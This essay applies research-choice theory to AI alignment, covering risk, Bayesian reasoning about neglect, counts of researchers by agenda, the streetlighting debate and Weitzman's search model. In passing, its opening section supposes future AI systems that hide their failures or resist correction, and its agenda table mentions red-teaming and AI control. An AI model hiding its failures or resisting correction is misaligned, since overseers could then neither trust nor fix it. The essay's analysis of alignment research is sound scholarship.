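# Deciding whether to explore unlikely, neglected research problems, with application to AI alignment

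## The choice a researcher faces

A scientist who chooses a research problem commits months or years of work before anyone knows whether it will produce a result. Economists, sociologists and others have studied how scientists choose, and *Research topic choice* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) describes this literature as dispersed across several fields. The choice is difficult when most experts expect a direction to fail but it would matter a great deal if they were wrong. Some of these directions deserve a trial and many probably don't, but it is hard to tell them apart with a reasonable amount of effort.

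AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, has many such cases. Suppose an alignment researcher has funding for a year and is free to choose her project. She could join a busy research agenda (a line of work with a shared aim and methods) such as interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a trained model produce its answers. She would have colleagues to ask, existing software to use and a decent chance of something publishable by the end of the year. Or she could test an idea of her own in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and abstractions are. Her idea is a definition of what it takes for a system to have a goal, precise enough to check against a real model. Most colleagues who have heard the idea think it won't work, and she herself gives it a one-in-twenty chance.

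That one in twenty is her *prior*, the probability she gives to the direction's success before anyone has tested it. A *low-prior problem* is one that informed people think will probably yield nothing. A *neglected* problem, by contrast, receives little skilled work relative to what success would be worth. A disease with a thousand researchers might be neglected, and perpetual motion machines shouldn't be called neglected even though almost nobody works on them.

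Her first option is mostly *exploitation*, continuing with approaches known to work, and her second is *exploration*, trying approaches of unknown value. The difference is one of degree, since interpretability has untried ideas too. She also has to distinguish a result's *private value*, its value to her, from its *social value*, its value to everyone. If her definition works, the whole field can use it, and she gets only part of the benefit. If she writes the tenth paper on a fashionable method, she gets a publication even though the field may gain very little.

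Alignment researchers disagree about which of these problems matter. Developers train modern AI systems on data and feedback rather than writing out rules for their behaviour, and training sometimes produces behaviour that nobody wanted. Some researchers concentrate on the failures of present models, where they can run experiments and measure the results. Others worry most about future systems that are capable enough to hide their failures or resist correction, and doubt that today's remedies will work on them. Experiments on present models can settle only part of this dispute. Researchers also disagree about how much time the field has, and those who expect very little tend to prefer work that will be useful soon.

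So when most colleagues expect an idea to fail, that is weaker evidence in alignment than in a field with a long record of similar attempts. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, imagine two proposals, each given a 20% chance of success by reviewers. One uses a method that has worked in about a fifth of past cases. For the other, the reviewers have no evidence and are guessing. Most people would prefer the first, because people dislike unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity, as well as bad odds. Stirling (2023) criticizes attaching numbers to research prospects in *Against misleading technocratic precision in research evaluation and wider policy*, a direct reply to Franzoni and Stephan. The alignment researcher's one in twenty is a guess. But Franzoni and Stephan point out that more knowledge can often resolve ambiguity, so a small trial might be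 worth running partly to find out the odds.

### Four ways to come away with nothing

People who call a project risky can mean several different things. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, distinguish four, and credit the list to Franzoni and Stephan. (Franzoni and Stephan's own scheme cuts things a little differently: what a project could find, how likely it is to find it, and what the finding would be worth.)

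Scientific risk is the chance that the world does not work the way a project needs it to. Early cancer immunotherapy carried a lot of it, because it seemed very hard to find a treatment that would turn the immune system against tumours and spare normal tissue.

Execution risk is the chance that the researchers botch the work. IceCube, a South Pole detector for subatomic particles called neutrinos, needs ice without bubbles, because bubbles scatter the light that its sensors pick up. The original proposal assumed that drilling to about 500 metres would be enough, but this was 1,000 metres too shallow, and the team set its instrument in bubbly ice. Francis Halzen, who had proposed the project, looked for a way to rescue it and found that the misplaced instrument was an extremely sensitive detector of exploding stars.

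Competitive risk is the risk that a rival publishes first. In the late 1970s, several groups were trying to make human insulin with recombinant DNA. The scientific risk looked limited because earlier work had established the basic techniques of gene splicing. But the execution was hard, and the company Genentech and a group at the University of California, San Francisco led an intense race to do it first.

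The remaining danger is that peers reject or ignore work that succeeds. In the mid-nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis had observations that supported handwashing, which is not technically difficult, but they conflicted with established medical opinion, and he put his career at risk.

The alignment researcher's two options carry different risks. In interpretability, she can be fairly sure that there is something to find, but many groups work on similar questions, and one of them may publish her result first. Her own idea has hardly any competitors, but its scientific risk is high, since there may be no clean definition of a goal to discover. It also carries some risk of indifference, since colleagues who don't follow the mathematics may never use it. These risks have different remedies; a more skilled collaborator, for example, reduces execution risk but not scientific risk.

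Separating these two also changes what she should conclude from a failure. Franzoni and Stephan calculate a project's chance of success by multiplying the probability that the outcome is there to be found by the probability that the method finds it if so. Say she thinks there is a 20% chance that a workable definition along her lines exists, and a 25% chance that she would find it within a year if it does, which together give her 5%. If the year ends in failure, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the definition exists falls only from 20% to about 16%, because she was likely to fail whether or not it existed. Colleagues who dismissed the idea because "someone tried that and it didn't work" would be giving the failure far too much weight.

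### Risk, novelty and value

Risk is easy to confuse with *novelty*, which is newness of topic, method or combination. Franzoni (2023), in *Funding risky research*, objects that many risky lines of work are not new at all, and are risky precisely because so many attempts have already failed. James Allison's cancer research is the example Franzoni and Stephan use. Allison had worked for years on antibodies that block CTLA-4, a molecule that dampens the immune system's response to tumours. By the mid-2000s cancer vaccines had shown very limited efficacy, several antibodies of another type had caused serious harm, clinicians were sceptical of the whole approach and drug companies had lost interest. Allison carried on regardless, with a small biotech company. US regulators approved the resulting drug in 2011 and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. For him the risky choice was to stay put. (It is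 also a story that people tell because it ended well. Scientists who persisted with equal conviction and got nowhere leave fewer traces.)

Novelty without much risk is just as common. An archaeologist who digs at a site that colleagues have already identified will find something new, though perhaps nothing important. In alignment, applying a standard interpretability method to a newly released model gives novel results with little risk, while returning to an old problem that several good researchers have abandoned is risky but not novel. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that among US medical research grants, riskier projects were renewed less often and more novel ones more often.

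A low chance of success implies neither low nor high value. Investors expect risky assets to offer higher returns because prices adjust until they do. Research has no such mechanism, as Franzoni and Stephan note, so a project can be both unlikely to succeed and trivial. A project can also be both likely to succeed and important. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, existing techniques were already good enough to guarantee eventual success. Azoulay and Greenblatt assume that risk and importance generally go together, but admit that the evidence for this is limited. A researcher defending a project that will probably fail therefore has to give reasons for its value other than its low chance of success.

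A project's negative results may be part of its value. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) describes the extreme case, which physicists call a no-lose theorem. Before 2012, physicists expected experiments at the Large Hadron Collider to be highly informative whether they confirmed the Higgs boson or excluded it. Few alignment projects would be as informative either way. Still, the researcher would save other people years if she could show that no definition of her general type can work, though she would save them nothing if she simply ran out of time.

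### Who can afford the failure

Franzoni and Stephan compare the cost of research to the price of a lottery ticket. Most failed research does no damage and leaves the field roughly where it was, minus the time and money spent on it. If the alignment researcher failed, then, the field would lose about one year of one person's work.

A failed project could harm the researcher much more. Gross (2024) describes an investigator whose project fails and who has little to show for the effort, and assumes that the people who judge the work can see neither effort nor risk. To them, a year spent on a brave idea that failed may look much like a year of doing nothing. In academic science, according to Azoulay and Greenblatt, this can lead to a lab closing because it wins no outside funding, and its head may lose the job and possibly the career.

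A funder has better odds of a success than a single researcher because it can back many projects at once. If it backs twenty independent projects, each with a one in twenty chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With fifty projects it is about 92%. Each researcher still has a 95% chance of failing. These figures assume that the projects are independent, which may not always be true in alignment. If all twenty projects rest on the same guess about how future AI systems will work, they may well fail together.

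A failed experiment can raise the expected return of later research, but mostly of research by other people. The researcher who ran it puts in the time and effort but gets little of the benefit from what was learned, so the experiment is worth less to that researcher than to society, even when everyone behaves sensibly.

None of this obliges a funder to back every long shot. Azoulay and Greenblatt raise the possibility that scientists are overconfident about their own projects, so that a researcher who estimates a one in twenty chance of success may actually have a one in two hundred chance. In that case, some outside restraint would benefit everyone.

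### From Peirce to pursuit-worthiness

In 1879, Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who also worked as a government-funded geoscientist, treated the choice of research as an economic problem. His "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" sets out what *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) calls an economic model of project selection. In a passage reprinted online as *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), Peirce argues that the more people know about a subject, the less each further piece of knowledge adds and the more it costs. A scientist should therefore begin with the study that offers the greatest return, continue until the next step offers no better return than starting another study, and then advance both together.

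If Peirce is right, interpretability could be the best agenda in alignment on average and still be the wrong choice for the next researcher, because others have already found the easy results. Applying the rule requires an estimate of the return on the first step of an untried study, and nobody has that estimate for a low-prior problem.

Kindi, in *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition*, recounts a 1959 conference on scientific talent at which psychologists praised divergent thinking, the capacity to go off in different directions. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, told them that science depends equally on convergent thinking, and called the pull between the two an "essential tension". He argued that only someone who knows precisely what to expect can recognise that something has gone wrong. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research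 Strategies*, liken Kuhn's tension to the one between exploitation and exploration.

Kuhn's point gives alignment researchers a reason to spend some time in the busy agenda before leaving it. This reason is probably weaker than it would be for a physicist, because alignment has no single settled body of theory to absorb. The chapter *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024) adds that Kuhn had in mind individuals working inside isolated disciplines, and that his argument may not hold for collaborative, interdisciplinary work. Perhaps a team can divide the roles, with one member who knows the tradition thoroughly and another who is willing to break with it.

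The current philosophical debate starts from Larry Laudan's 1977 distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, while pursuing it only means working on it, which a scientist can reasonably do even if she thinks the theory is probably false. Without this distinction, it is hard to see how new theories could get started, since they nearly always begin with less support than their established rivals. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robert Warren's early theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Much of the research at the time favoured excess acid as the cause, so accepting the theory would have been premature, but it was well worth pursuing, a quality philosophers call *pursuit-worthiness*.

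Philosophers have had more trouble saying how to recognise an idea worth pursuing. Laudan proposed choosing the research tradition that is currently solving problems fastest. But a new idea has no record of solving anything, and an idea that nobody works on will show no progress however good it is, so this criterion is nearly useless for neglected directions. Fischer and others, following Peirce, define the pursuit-worthiness of a project as its expected gain in knowledge minus the effort it takes. Fischer acknowledges that nobody can usually calculate this. The calculation requires a common unit for knowledge and effort, and a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Duerr and Fischer treat the definition mainly as a way of making people state which benefits and drawbacks they have in mind, and from whose point of view.

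Jamie Shaw is more sceptical. He argues that for research with no practical deadline, scientists might as well treat all proposals as equally promising. He cites studies in which reviewers' scores somewhat predict success within about five years, but predict little beyond that. Fischer replies that even foundational research has deadlines, because a line of work that stalls for too long loses its researchers. Alignment fits badly into Shaw's division between research with and without a deadline. Many alignment researchers believe they face a deadline, yet the outcomes of work such as agent foundations are as hard to foresee as those of any basic science.

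This literature also distinguishes whether a community should pursue an idea from whether a particular person should, given her training, her skills and the facilities she can use. The distinction matters directly to the researcher with her free year. A colleague whose work is experimental can believe that agent foundations deserves five more people and still be right not to become one of them.

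## Checking whether a direction is neglected, and why

The alignment researcher with a free year believes that hardly anyone works on ideas like hers, and she should check this before she relies on it. She can count people, publications, or the projects that training programmes offer to newcomers. All three counts are rough, though they are wrong in different ways.

### Counting people, papers and projects

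According to a September 2025 count of AI safety organisations, about 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment and related work such as testing models for dangerous abilities. The number had been growing by about 21% a year. Only three active organisations on the list focused mainly on agent foundations: Dovetail Research with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. Together they made up 1.3% of the total, compared with about 20% (122 people) for interpretability.

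Agent foundations was larger until recently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, had another ten people in the field before it ended that research in 2024 and turned to advocacy.

These shares are imprecise because the list gives each organisation a single label. All forty safety staff at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, and without them the interpretability count drops to 82. Someone who works on agent foundations inside a large company, or alone on a grant, may not appear at all. One reader, a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, estimated its technical staff at eighteen, where the list has ten, and pointed to missing Chinese groups and to academics who work on safety without using the word. The list also overcounts by including Apart Research twice, once with ten staff and once with forty.

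The biggest uncertainty is whether to count company staff who adjust models after initial training to make them behave better. According to an estimate in a yearly catalogue of alignment research, more than 500 people do this "in some sense". Counting all of them would nearly double the estimated size of the field.

A contractor who spent several weeks in spring 2026 mapping the field for MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, had similar trouble. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes a funder who was easy to count four times because they held senior positions at four organisations, while the contractor was on no organisation's staff list. Another organisation supports young researchers on many global problems and spends perhaps 10–25% of its effort on AI, so it is hard to say how many of its employees to count.

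Most of this doesn't matter for the researcher's purposes. Agent foundations would make up even 5% of the field only if the 2025 count had missed about 24 people who work on it and nobody who works on anything else.

Publications give her a second estimate. The 2025 edition of the yearly catalogue sorts about 800 links, mostly papers and forum posts, by research agenda. A few of its entries show the spread:

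| Agenda | What its researchers do | Outputs listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attack current models to see what goes wrong | 57 |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal activity into separate, readable features | 44 |
| Capability evaluations | Test what models are able to do | 34 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a model | 33 |
| AI control | Get useful work from a model that might be hostile | 22 |
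| Agent foundations | Define agency, optimisation and related concepts | 10 |
| Natural abstractions | Ask whether different minds arrive at the same concepts | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 6 |
| Tiling agents | Study whether an agent that modifies itself keeps its goals | 4 |

Agent foundations again comes out at a little over 1%. A broader definition would also include the last three rows of the table, bringing the total to thirty outputs, or nearly 4%. Her own problem, how to define a goal, is narrower than any row. To find out how many people are working on it, she has to read the thirty outputs, which would take perhaps a week and is probably the best use of her time at this stage.

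Counting papers makes some agendas look busier than they are. An experiment on an existing model can yield a paper in a few months, while theoretical work may take years, so ten theoretical papers could represent more work than thirty experimental ones. The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and warn that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". Errors also affect the smallest entries most. People behind one agenda with three listed outputs complained that all three titles were made up, apparently by a language model, although the links were correct.

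Both methods are slow to register change, but fellowships, the short programmes in which newcomers work under a mentor, give an earlier indication of where people are going. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg collected the public project lists of four of them (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and tagged every project by theme, treating each as a bet on where to train the next researchers. Anyone can repeat this for a single programme. SPAR (2026), for example, listed 137 projects with themes for its spring round. Many projects will have several themes. One on detecting deception from a model's internal signals is tagged with alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. The themes' shares therefore add up to more than 100%, and whoever counts has to decide how to split projects between themes. If no mentor on any of the lists offers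 a project near a researcher's idea, she can expect few others to be working on it next year.

### Why nobody is working on it

Suppose she confirms that nobody is working on a definition like hers. Researchers may have tried the idea and failed, which would be evidence against it. They may think well of it but avoid it because the work is slow to bring papers, colleagues or funding, which would hardly be evidence either way. Or the idea may never have occurred to anyone with the training to pursue it, in which case she has no reason to change her prior.

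Failures are the hardest of these to detect, because people often don't publish them. For example, someone might have spent four months on the same definition in 2019, found that it failed on the third test case, and moved on without writing anything because he had no theorem or other result. The published record would then look the same as if nobody had ever had the idea.

Interpretability has a better record than most agendas. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind explained that over the past year it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it could measure progress directly. The team had also published negative results for sparse autoencoders, the main tool of the sparse coding work in the table. (So the interpretability agenda with the most outputs in 2025 was one in which a leading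 team had been disappointed. A crowd is no proof of promise either.)

A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar move at Anthropic. The interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks, and now prefers work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Several of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning catches less, and the company needs to find out why its models misbehaved in recent incidents. By 2028, few people might still be working on complete reverse-engineering. A newcomer who noticed this could learn from the two posts that the teams left partly because some tools had disappointed and partly because they had more urgent work, which is much weaker evidence against the direction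 than if failure had been the only reason.

Where nobody has written such a post, she will have to find people to ask. Old editions of the yearly catalogue help, since if an agenda is listed one year and gone two years later, the older edition gives names she can write to. The compilers also track directions that didn't work out and organisations that published nothing that year. The obvious people to ask about agent foundations are those who worked at MIRI before 2024. She should also search for the problem under other names, since philosophers and economists were trying to define goals long before anyone worried about AI.

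When a researcher talks to people whose earlier attempts failed, she needs to learn what they tried, for how long, and where it failed. Suppose she initially gives the idea a 5% chance of being sound. If a team made a serious attempt that had an 80% chance of succeeding if the idea were sound, their failure should lower her estimate to about 1%. A failed summer project that had only a 25% chance of succeeding if the idea were sound should lower it only to 3.8%.

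### What neglect does to a prior

A researcher often won't find out why a direction is neglected. She can then use Bayes' rule to decide how much the neglect should count against the idea.

Imagine a thousand ideas, each with the same 5% prior as hers. Fifty of them are promising, in the sense that they would succeed if someone worked on them properly, and 950 are not. Suppose good ideas usually attract somebody, so that only 30% of the promising ones stay unworked, against 90% of the unpromising ones. That leaves 15 promising ideas and 855 unpromising ones with nobody on them. If hers is one of these 870, its chance of success is 15/870:

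P(promising | unworked) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 1.7%

On these assumptions, learning that an idea is neglected cuts the chance that it is good to about a third of what it was. So it is partly reasonable to suspect that if an idea were any good, someone would already be working on it.

But if hardly anyone has looked at this part of the subject, promising ideas go unexplored nearly as often as unpromising ones, say 85% of the time against 90%. The same calculation then gives 4.7%, so she learns almost nothing from the neglect. How much she learns depends only on the ratio of the two percentages, which was one to three in the first case and is nearly one to one here.

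Her estimate of one in twenty already reflects her colleagues' doubts, and some colleagues may doubt the idea mainly because they have never seen anyone work on it. If so, she has already counted the neglect and shouldn't count it again. She can try to avoid this by asking them for a specific reason why the definition should fail, and giving little weight to the doubts of those who have none.

She therefore needs to know how often a promising idea in alignment has nobody working on it. Nobody has measured this. The closest thing to a measurement is a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, reported in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has brought many people into alignment.) The researchers generally disagreed that current research was on track to solve alignment,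 and they did not think existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. If they were right, the second calculation is closer to the truth than the first.

The sample was small and self-selected. AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on two internet forums and offered a $40 donation to charity for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30, and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years, although 18% were helping to lead an organisation. AE Studio also had a stake in the result, because it pursues what it calls neglected approaches to alignment, and it took the result as support for them.

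The same people rated evaluations and interpretability as the most promising directions and put theoretical work near the bottom. AE Studio suspects that they prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is tangible and brings prestige, but they may simply think these directions work better. Someone can consistently believe that a field needs more approaches and that the neglected ones now on offer are mostly bad. The survey therefore gives her a reason to look outside the busy agendas, but not to choose agent foundations in particular. It also reflects opinion in 2024, before much of the field's recent growth. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, but about the skills they wanted to hire, not about gaps in the research.

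### Searching under the streetlight

Some researchers think the alignment field is systematically biased against its most important problems. The best-known version of this claim is in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) by John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions. He begins with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park and looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers are *streetlighting*, which means working on problems because they are easy to make progress on, whether or not they matter most.

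His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two hypothetical new graduates, Alice and Bob, who each have a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its sensors show something else. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a judge can find the truth. By the end, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob has some toy results. He and his funders think he is making progress, so he carries on. Funders can easily see that Bob has produced something but find it very hard to tell whether it will ever matter, so they reward the output. If this happens with a few hundred people, most of the field will end up working on whatever yields results quickly.

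Wentworth concedes that under this model the easy problems could still happen to be the right ones. He doesn't discuss what happens to Alice's new understanding, but her failed attempt is unpublished, so the next person to take up the problem may have to repeat her months of work to learn the same things.

Wentworth adds a second mechanism because he sees newcomers turn to easy problems before selection has had time to act on them. Carol is also studying latent knowledge. She notices that if an AI can tamper with its own sensors, some failures will be undetectable, and wonders whether she could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all. Within seconds she finds nowhere to start, flinches, and goes back to something easier. She might justify this afterwards by adding an assumption that makes the problem manageable, saying that the easier version is useful in its own right, or hoping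 that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one. Wentworth thinks that most often she never considers the matter, because her friends treat her work as useful. He believes that people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc can see how to start on the hard problems when Carol can't, and that the field should recruit more of them.

Nate Soares of MIRI had made a related complaint two years earlier. He saw the central problem as the possibility that an AI system's abilities may suddenly extend far beyond what it was trained on, while the training that kept it well behaved does not extend with them. He went through about a dozen proposals and asked whether each would solve this problem if it succeeded on its own terms. He thought most would not, because they assumed the problem away or tried to go around it. He believed most of the field's working hours were going to something else,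 and he predicted "death by problem not assailed".

Soares didn't demand that everyone share his favourite approach. For instance, he doubted natural abstractions but counted it as a real attempt, and wrote that he would think the odds might be good if two hundred people were making a hundred largely unrelated attempts of that kind. Funders use the same reasoning to justify backing many long shots. He also admitted that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans and hadn't shown most of the people involved what he wrote about them.

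Critics of Wentworth's essay reply that it is sensible to choose problems partly for their tractability, as long as researchers keep asking whether the problems matter. They also doubt that anyone knows which problems are the hard core of alignment. Paul Christiano, for example, has published a list of 27 points that includes many disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is, like him, one of the field's best-known theorists. If experts' lists of core problems all differ, most are wrong, and a researcher who commits to one may spend years on something irrelevant. The critics consider this at least as common a failure as streetlighting. One of them guesses that decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, once took about 30% of alignment researchers' time, which he thinks was far too much. He suspects that MIRI chose decision theory partly because it could hire people to work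 on it, which would make MIRI's work streetlighting too.

They also defend Carol. Many of the supposed core problems are observations, such as that nobody understands what happens inside a large network, and an observation doesn't give a researcher a specific task to work on. When mathematicians can't solve a problem, they routinely work on a simpler version first. What Wentworth calls rationalising may just be competent problem-solving.

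Readers still disagreed about the essay when they reviewed it a year later. One found the account of flinching insightful, but thought that people can also do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming at a solution. Another thought most of the essay was a complaint that other researchers have different taste.

### Testing the two sides

The counts of fifty-seven outputs on red-teaming and ten on agent foundations fit Wentworth's view, but they would also fit his critics' view if red-teaming is useful and agent foundations is stuck, so they don't show who is right. Wentworth openly assumes that the popular work is misdirected and refers doubters to other essays, so readers who don't already accept this have little reason to accept his explanation of it.

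Wentworth's proposed remedy is easier to test. If researchers avoid hard problems because they lack skill, the arrival of more skilled people should change what the field works on. Critics note that alignment already employs many people with doctorates in physics and machine learning, and that the typical MATS participant is now a physics PhD or an experienced technical professional. Yet by Wentworth's account, most of the field is still streetlighting. This suggests that rewards matter more than ability, though it isn't conclusive, since newcomers largely choose among the projects their mentors offer. It is also consistent with the Alice and Bob story, which requires only that funders find output easier to judge than importance.

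The critics' case also has a weak point. They acknowledge that simplifying a problem is a good method only if somebody later returns to the full version. If researchers on an agenda never drop their simplifying assumptions, their work is an example of the streetlight effect, whatever they intended. Someone could check this one agenda at a time. For example, if the early papers on latent knowledge assume reliable sensors, they could check whether later papers drop that assumption or keep it and report better scores.

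The two interpretability teams are a mixed case by this standard. Lindsey's reasons for Anthropic's change of course include real incidents and the growing difficulty of monitoring models, so that team was considering what matters as well as what is feasible. But both teams have moved effort away from the more ambitious version of their problem, and possibly no one will return to it.

Someone who fully accepts Wentworth's view might treat neglect as a good sign. If the field avoids important ideas because they are hard, promising ideas could be neglected more often than unpromising ones. If the rates were, say, 95% and 85%, learning that an idea is neglected would raise the researcher's probability that it is promising from 5% to only 5.6%. This small increase depends on a strong assumption, which also fits agent foundations badly, since MIRI employed people to work on it for years and then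 stopped.

She might reasonably guess that nobody works on 60% of promising ideas like hers, compared with 90% of unpromising ones. That would lower her prior to about 3.4%. Talking to one person who worked on goals at MIRI could change that estimate more than any further counting.

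## Calculating whether an unlikely idea deserves a trial

The alignment researcher might give her definition of a goal anywhere from under a 2% to a 5% chance of success, depending on what she learns about earlier attempts. Whether that is enough to justify a trial depends on what success would be worth and what the trial would cost. The usual way to combine the three is to calculate the *expected value* by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability, adding up the results and subtracting the cost.

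Suppose a safe interpretability project has an 80% chance of producing something worth 20 units to the field, and her definition has a 5% chance of producing something worth 100. Each takes a year of work, worth 1 unit. (Only the ratios between these values matter.) The safe project has an expected value of 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 15, and the definition has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4. If she and everyone else who does this calculation pick the project with the higher expected value, none of them will try the definition.

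### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

People who want to do as much good as possible often compare whole problems in a similar way. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, splits the good that one more person can do into three factors and multiplies them. Scale, also called importance, is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Solvability, also called tractability, is the expected share of the problem that doubling the effort on it would solve. Neglectedness is the proportion by which one more person would increase the existing effort. The scores are logarithmic, so two extra points mean a factor of ten.

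By the September 2025 count, about 122 people worked on interpretability and eight worked at organisations focused on agent foundations. One more person would therefore increase the agent foundations workforce by a percentage about fifteen times larger, which is worth about 2.4 points on the 80,000 Hours scale. But 80,000 Hours treats a difference of three points or less as a close call, because the scores are rough. The advantage would also disappear if doubling the effort on agent foundations solved only a fifteenth as much of the problem as doubling the effort on interpretability, and nobody knows whether that is the case.

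The framework is also meant for assessing problems, whereas agent foundations is one approach to a problem. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gives the example of climate change, which gets plenty of attention while only a few organisations work on preserving rainforests. The framework is awkward to apply to solutions because there are more solutions than problems, and solutions nobody has thought of can't be listed.

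A more serious gap, for her purposes, is that 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving all of a problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. The two differ for someone who can try again, because after a long shot fails, she knows it has failed and can do something else. The guide mentions that trying a new problem yields information about how solvable it is, and suggests counting this information under scale, but gives no way to calculate its value.

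An expected-value calculation can also undervalue a project if she treats it as all or nothing. Suppose the definition would cost 6 units in full, giving it an expected value of 5 − 6 = −1. Suppose also that she spends the first unit on a pilot on a few small models, which has an 80% chance of ruling out the idea and never rules out a sound one. She then has only a 20% chance of having to spend the other 5 units, so her expected cost falls to 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 and the project's expected value rises to 5 − 2 = 3.

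### Weitzman's boxes

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out how to search when each attempt has a cost and the searcher can stop at any time. In his model, a searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes, each containing a reward of unknown size. She knows the cost of opening each box and the probability of each possible reward, and the boxes' contents are independent of each other. She opens the boxes one at a time, and when she stops, she keeps only the best reward she has found, much as a firm that develops two ways of making the same product will use only the better one.

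The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of boxes, but the best plan turns out to be simple. For each box she calculates a *reservation value*, the sure payoff at which she would be indifferent between stopping and paying to open that box. Call the sure payoff z, the cost of opening the box c and the reward inside it X. If she already has z and opens the box, she gains X − z when the reward is bigger than z. Otherwise she gains nothing, because she can still fall back on z. She is indifferent when the cost equals the average gain:

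c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

Here E means the average over all possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. If the box holds a prize R with probability p and is otherwise empty, the average gain is p(R − z). Setting this equal to c and rearranging gives

z = R − c/p.

The last term, c/p, is what a success would cost on average if she could repeat attempts like this one until one worked. If each attempt costs 1 and has a 5% chance of working, c/p is 20.

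She opens boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops once the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. Each box's reservation value depends only on that box, so she can add a new one without recalculating the others.

Weitzman illustrates this with a firm considering two technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. In *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) leave out the interest included in the original example, and get reservation values of 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. The firm should therefore develop omega first, although most people would start with alpha because it is cheaper, has a higher average payoff and can't fail completely. The whole plan is worth 78 if the firm starts with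 omega and 75 if it starts with alpha.

This is because bad outcomes hardly affect the order. If omega yields nothing, the firm loses the 20 it spent and goes on to alpha. The only reason to try a particular project early is the chance that it will end the search, which depends on its best outcomes. Weitzman therefore calls options with a low probability and a high payoff "prime candidates for early investigation". He distinguishes a project's place in the order from its value. Alpha is still more valuable than omega, since the firm would lose more without it.

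### The safe project and the long shot

The reservation value is 20 − 1/0.8 = 18.75 for the alignment researcher's safe project and 100 − 1/0.05 = 80 for her definition. If she could do both, she should start with the definition.

She then runs the trial, which reduces her total by 1. With probability 0.05 she gets 100 and stops, and with probability 0.95 she goes on to the safe project, which is worth 15. The plan's expected value is −1 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 15 = 18.25.

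If she started with the safe project instead, she would want to try the definition afterwards even if the safe project succeeded, since its reward of 20 is well below 80. So she would always try both. The best reward she finds would average 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.8 × 20 = 20.2, and subtracting the cost of 2 leaves 18.2.

| Plan | Value if the definition has a 5% chance | Value if it has a 1.7% chance |
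|---|---|---|
| Definition first, then the safe project if it fails | 18.25 | 15.47 |
| Safe project first, then the definition | 18.20 | 15.45 |
| Safe project alone | 15 | 15 |
| Definition alone | 4 | 0.72 |

Choosing the right order adds only 0.05, because it helps only the one time in twenty when the definition works and she can skip the safe project. Being able to try both, in either order, is worth 3.2 more than the safe project alone. So nearly all the gain comes from making both attempts, which a field can do easily but one person often can't. Two researchers could even run the projects in the same year, and the field would get the 18.2 sooner.

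The second column uses a probability of one in 58, her estimate if neglect is strong evidence against an idea. The definition's reservation value is then 100 − 58 = 42, so she should still try it first, although including it now adds less than half a unit. The two projects tie when 100 − 1/p = 18.75, or p is about 1.2%. Between 1% and that value, she should try the definition only if the safe project fails. Below 1% she shouldn't try it, because a success would use more units on average than the prize is worth.

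Having many long shots available doesn't by itself make them worth trying. AE Studio imagines 100 neglected approaches, each with a 1% chance of proving crucial, and calculates a 63% chance that at least one will. But if each trial costs 1 and the prize is 100, someone who tries them in turn until one works will spend about 63 on average and win about 63, for an expected net gain of zero. With a prize of 200, the programme would be well worth doing, so the case for it depends on costs and prizes as well as the chance of success.

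### One attempt, or too little time

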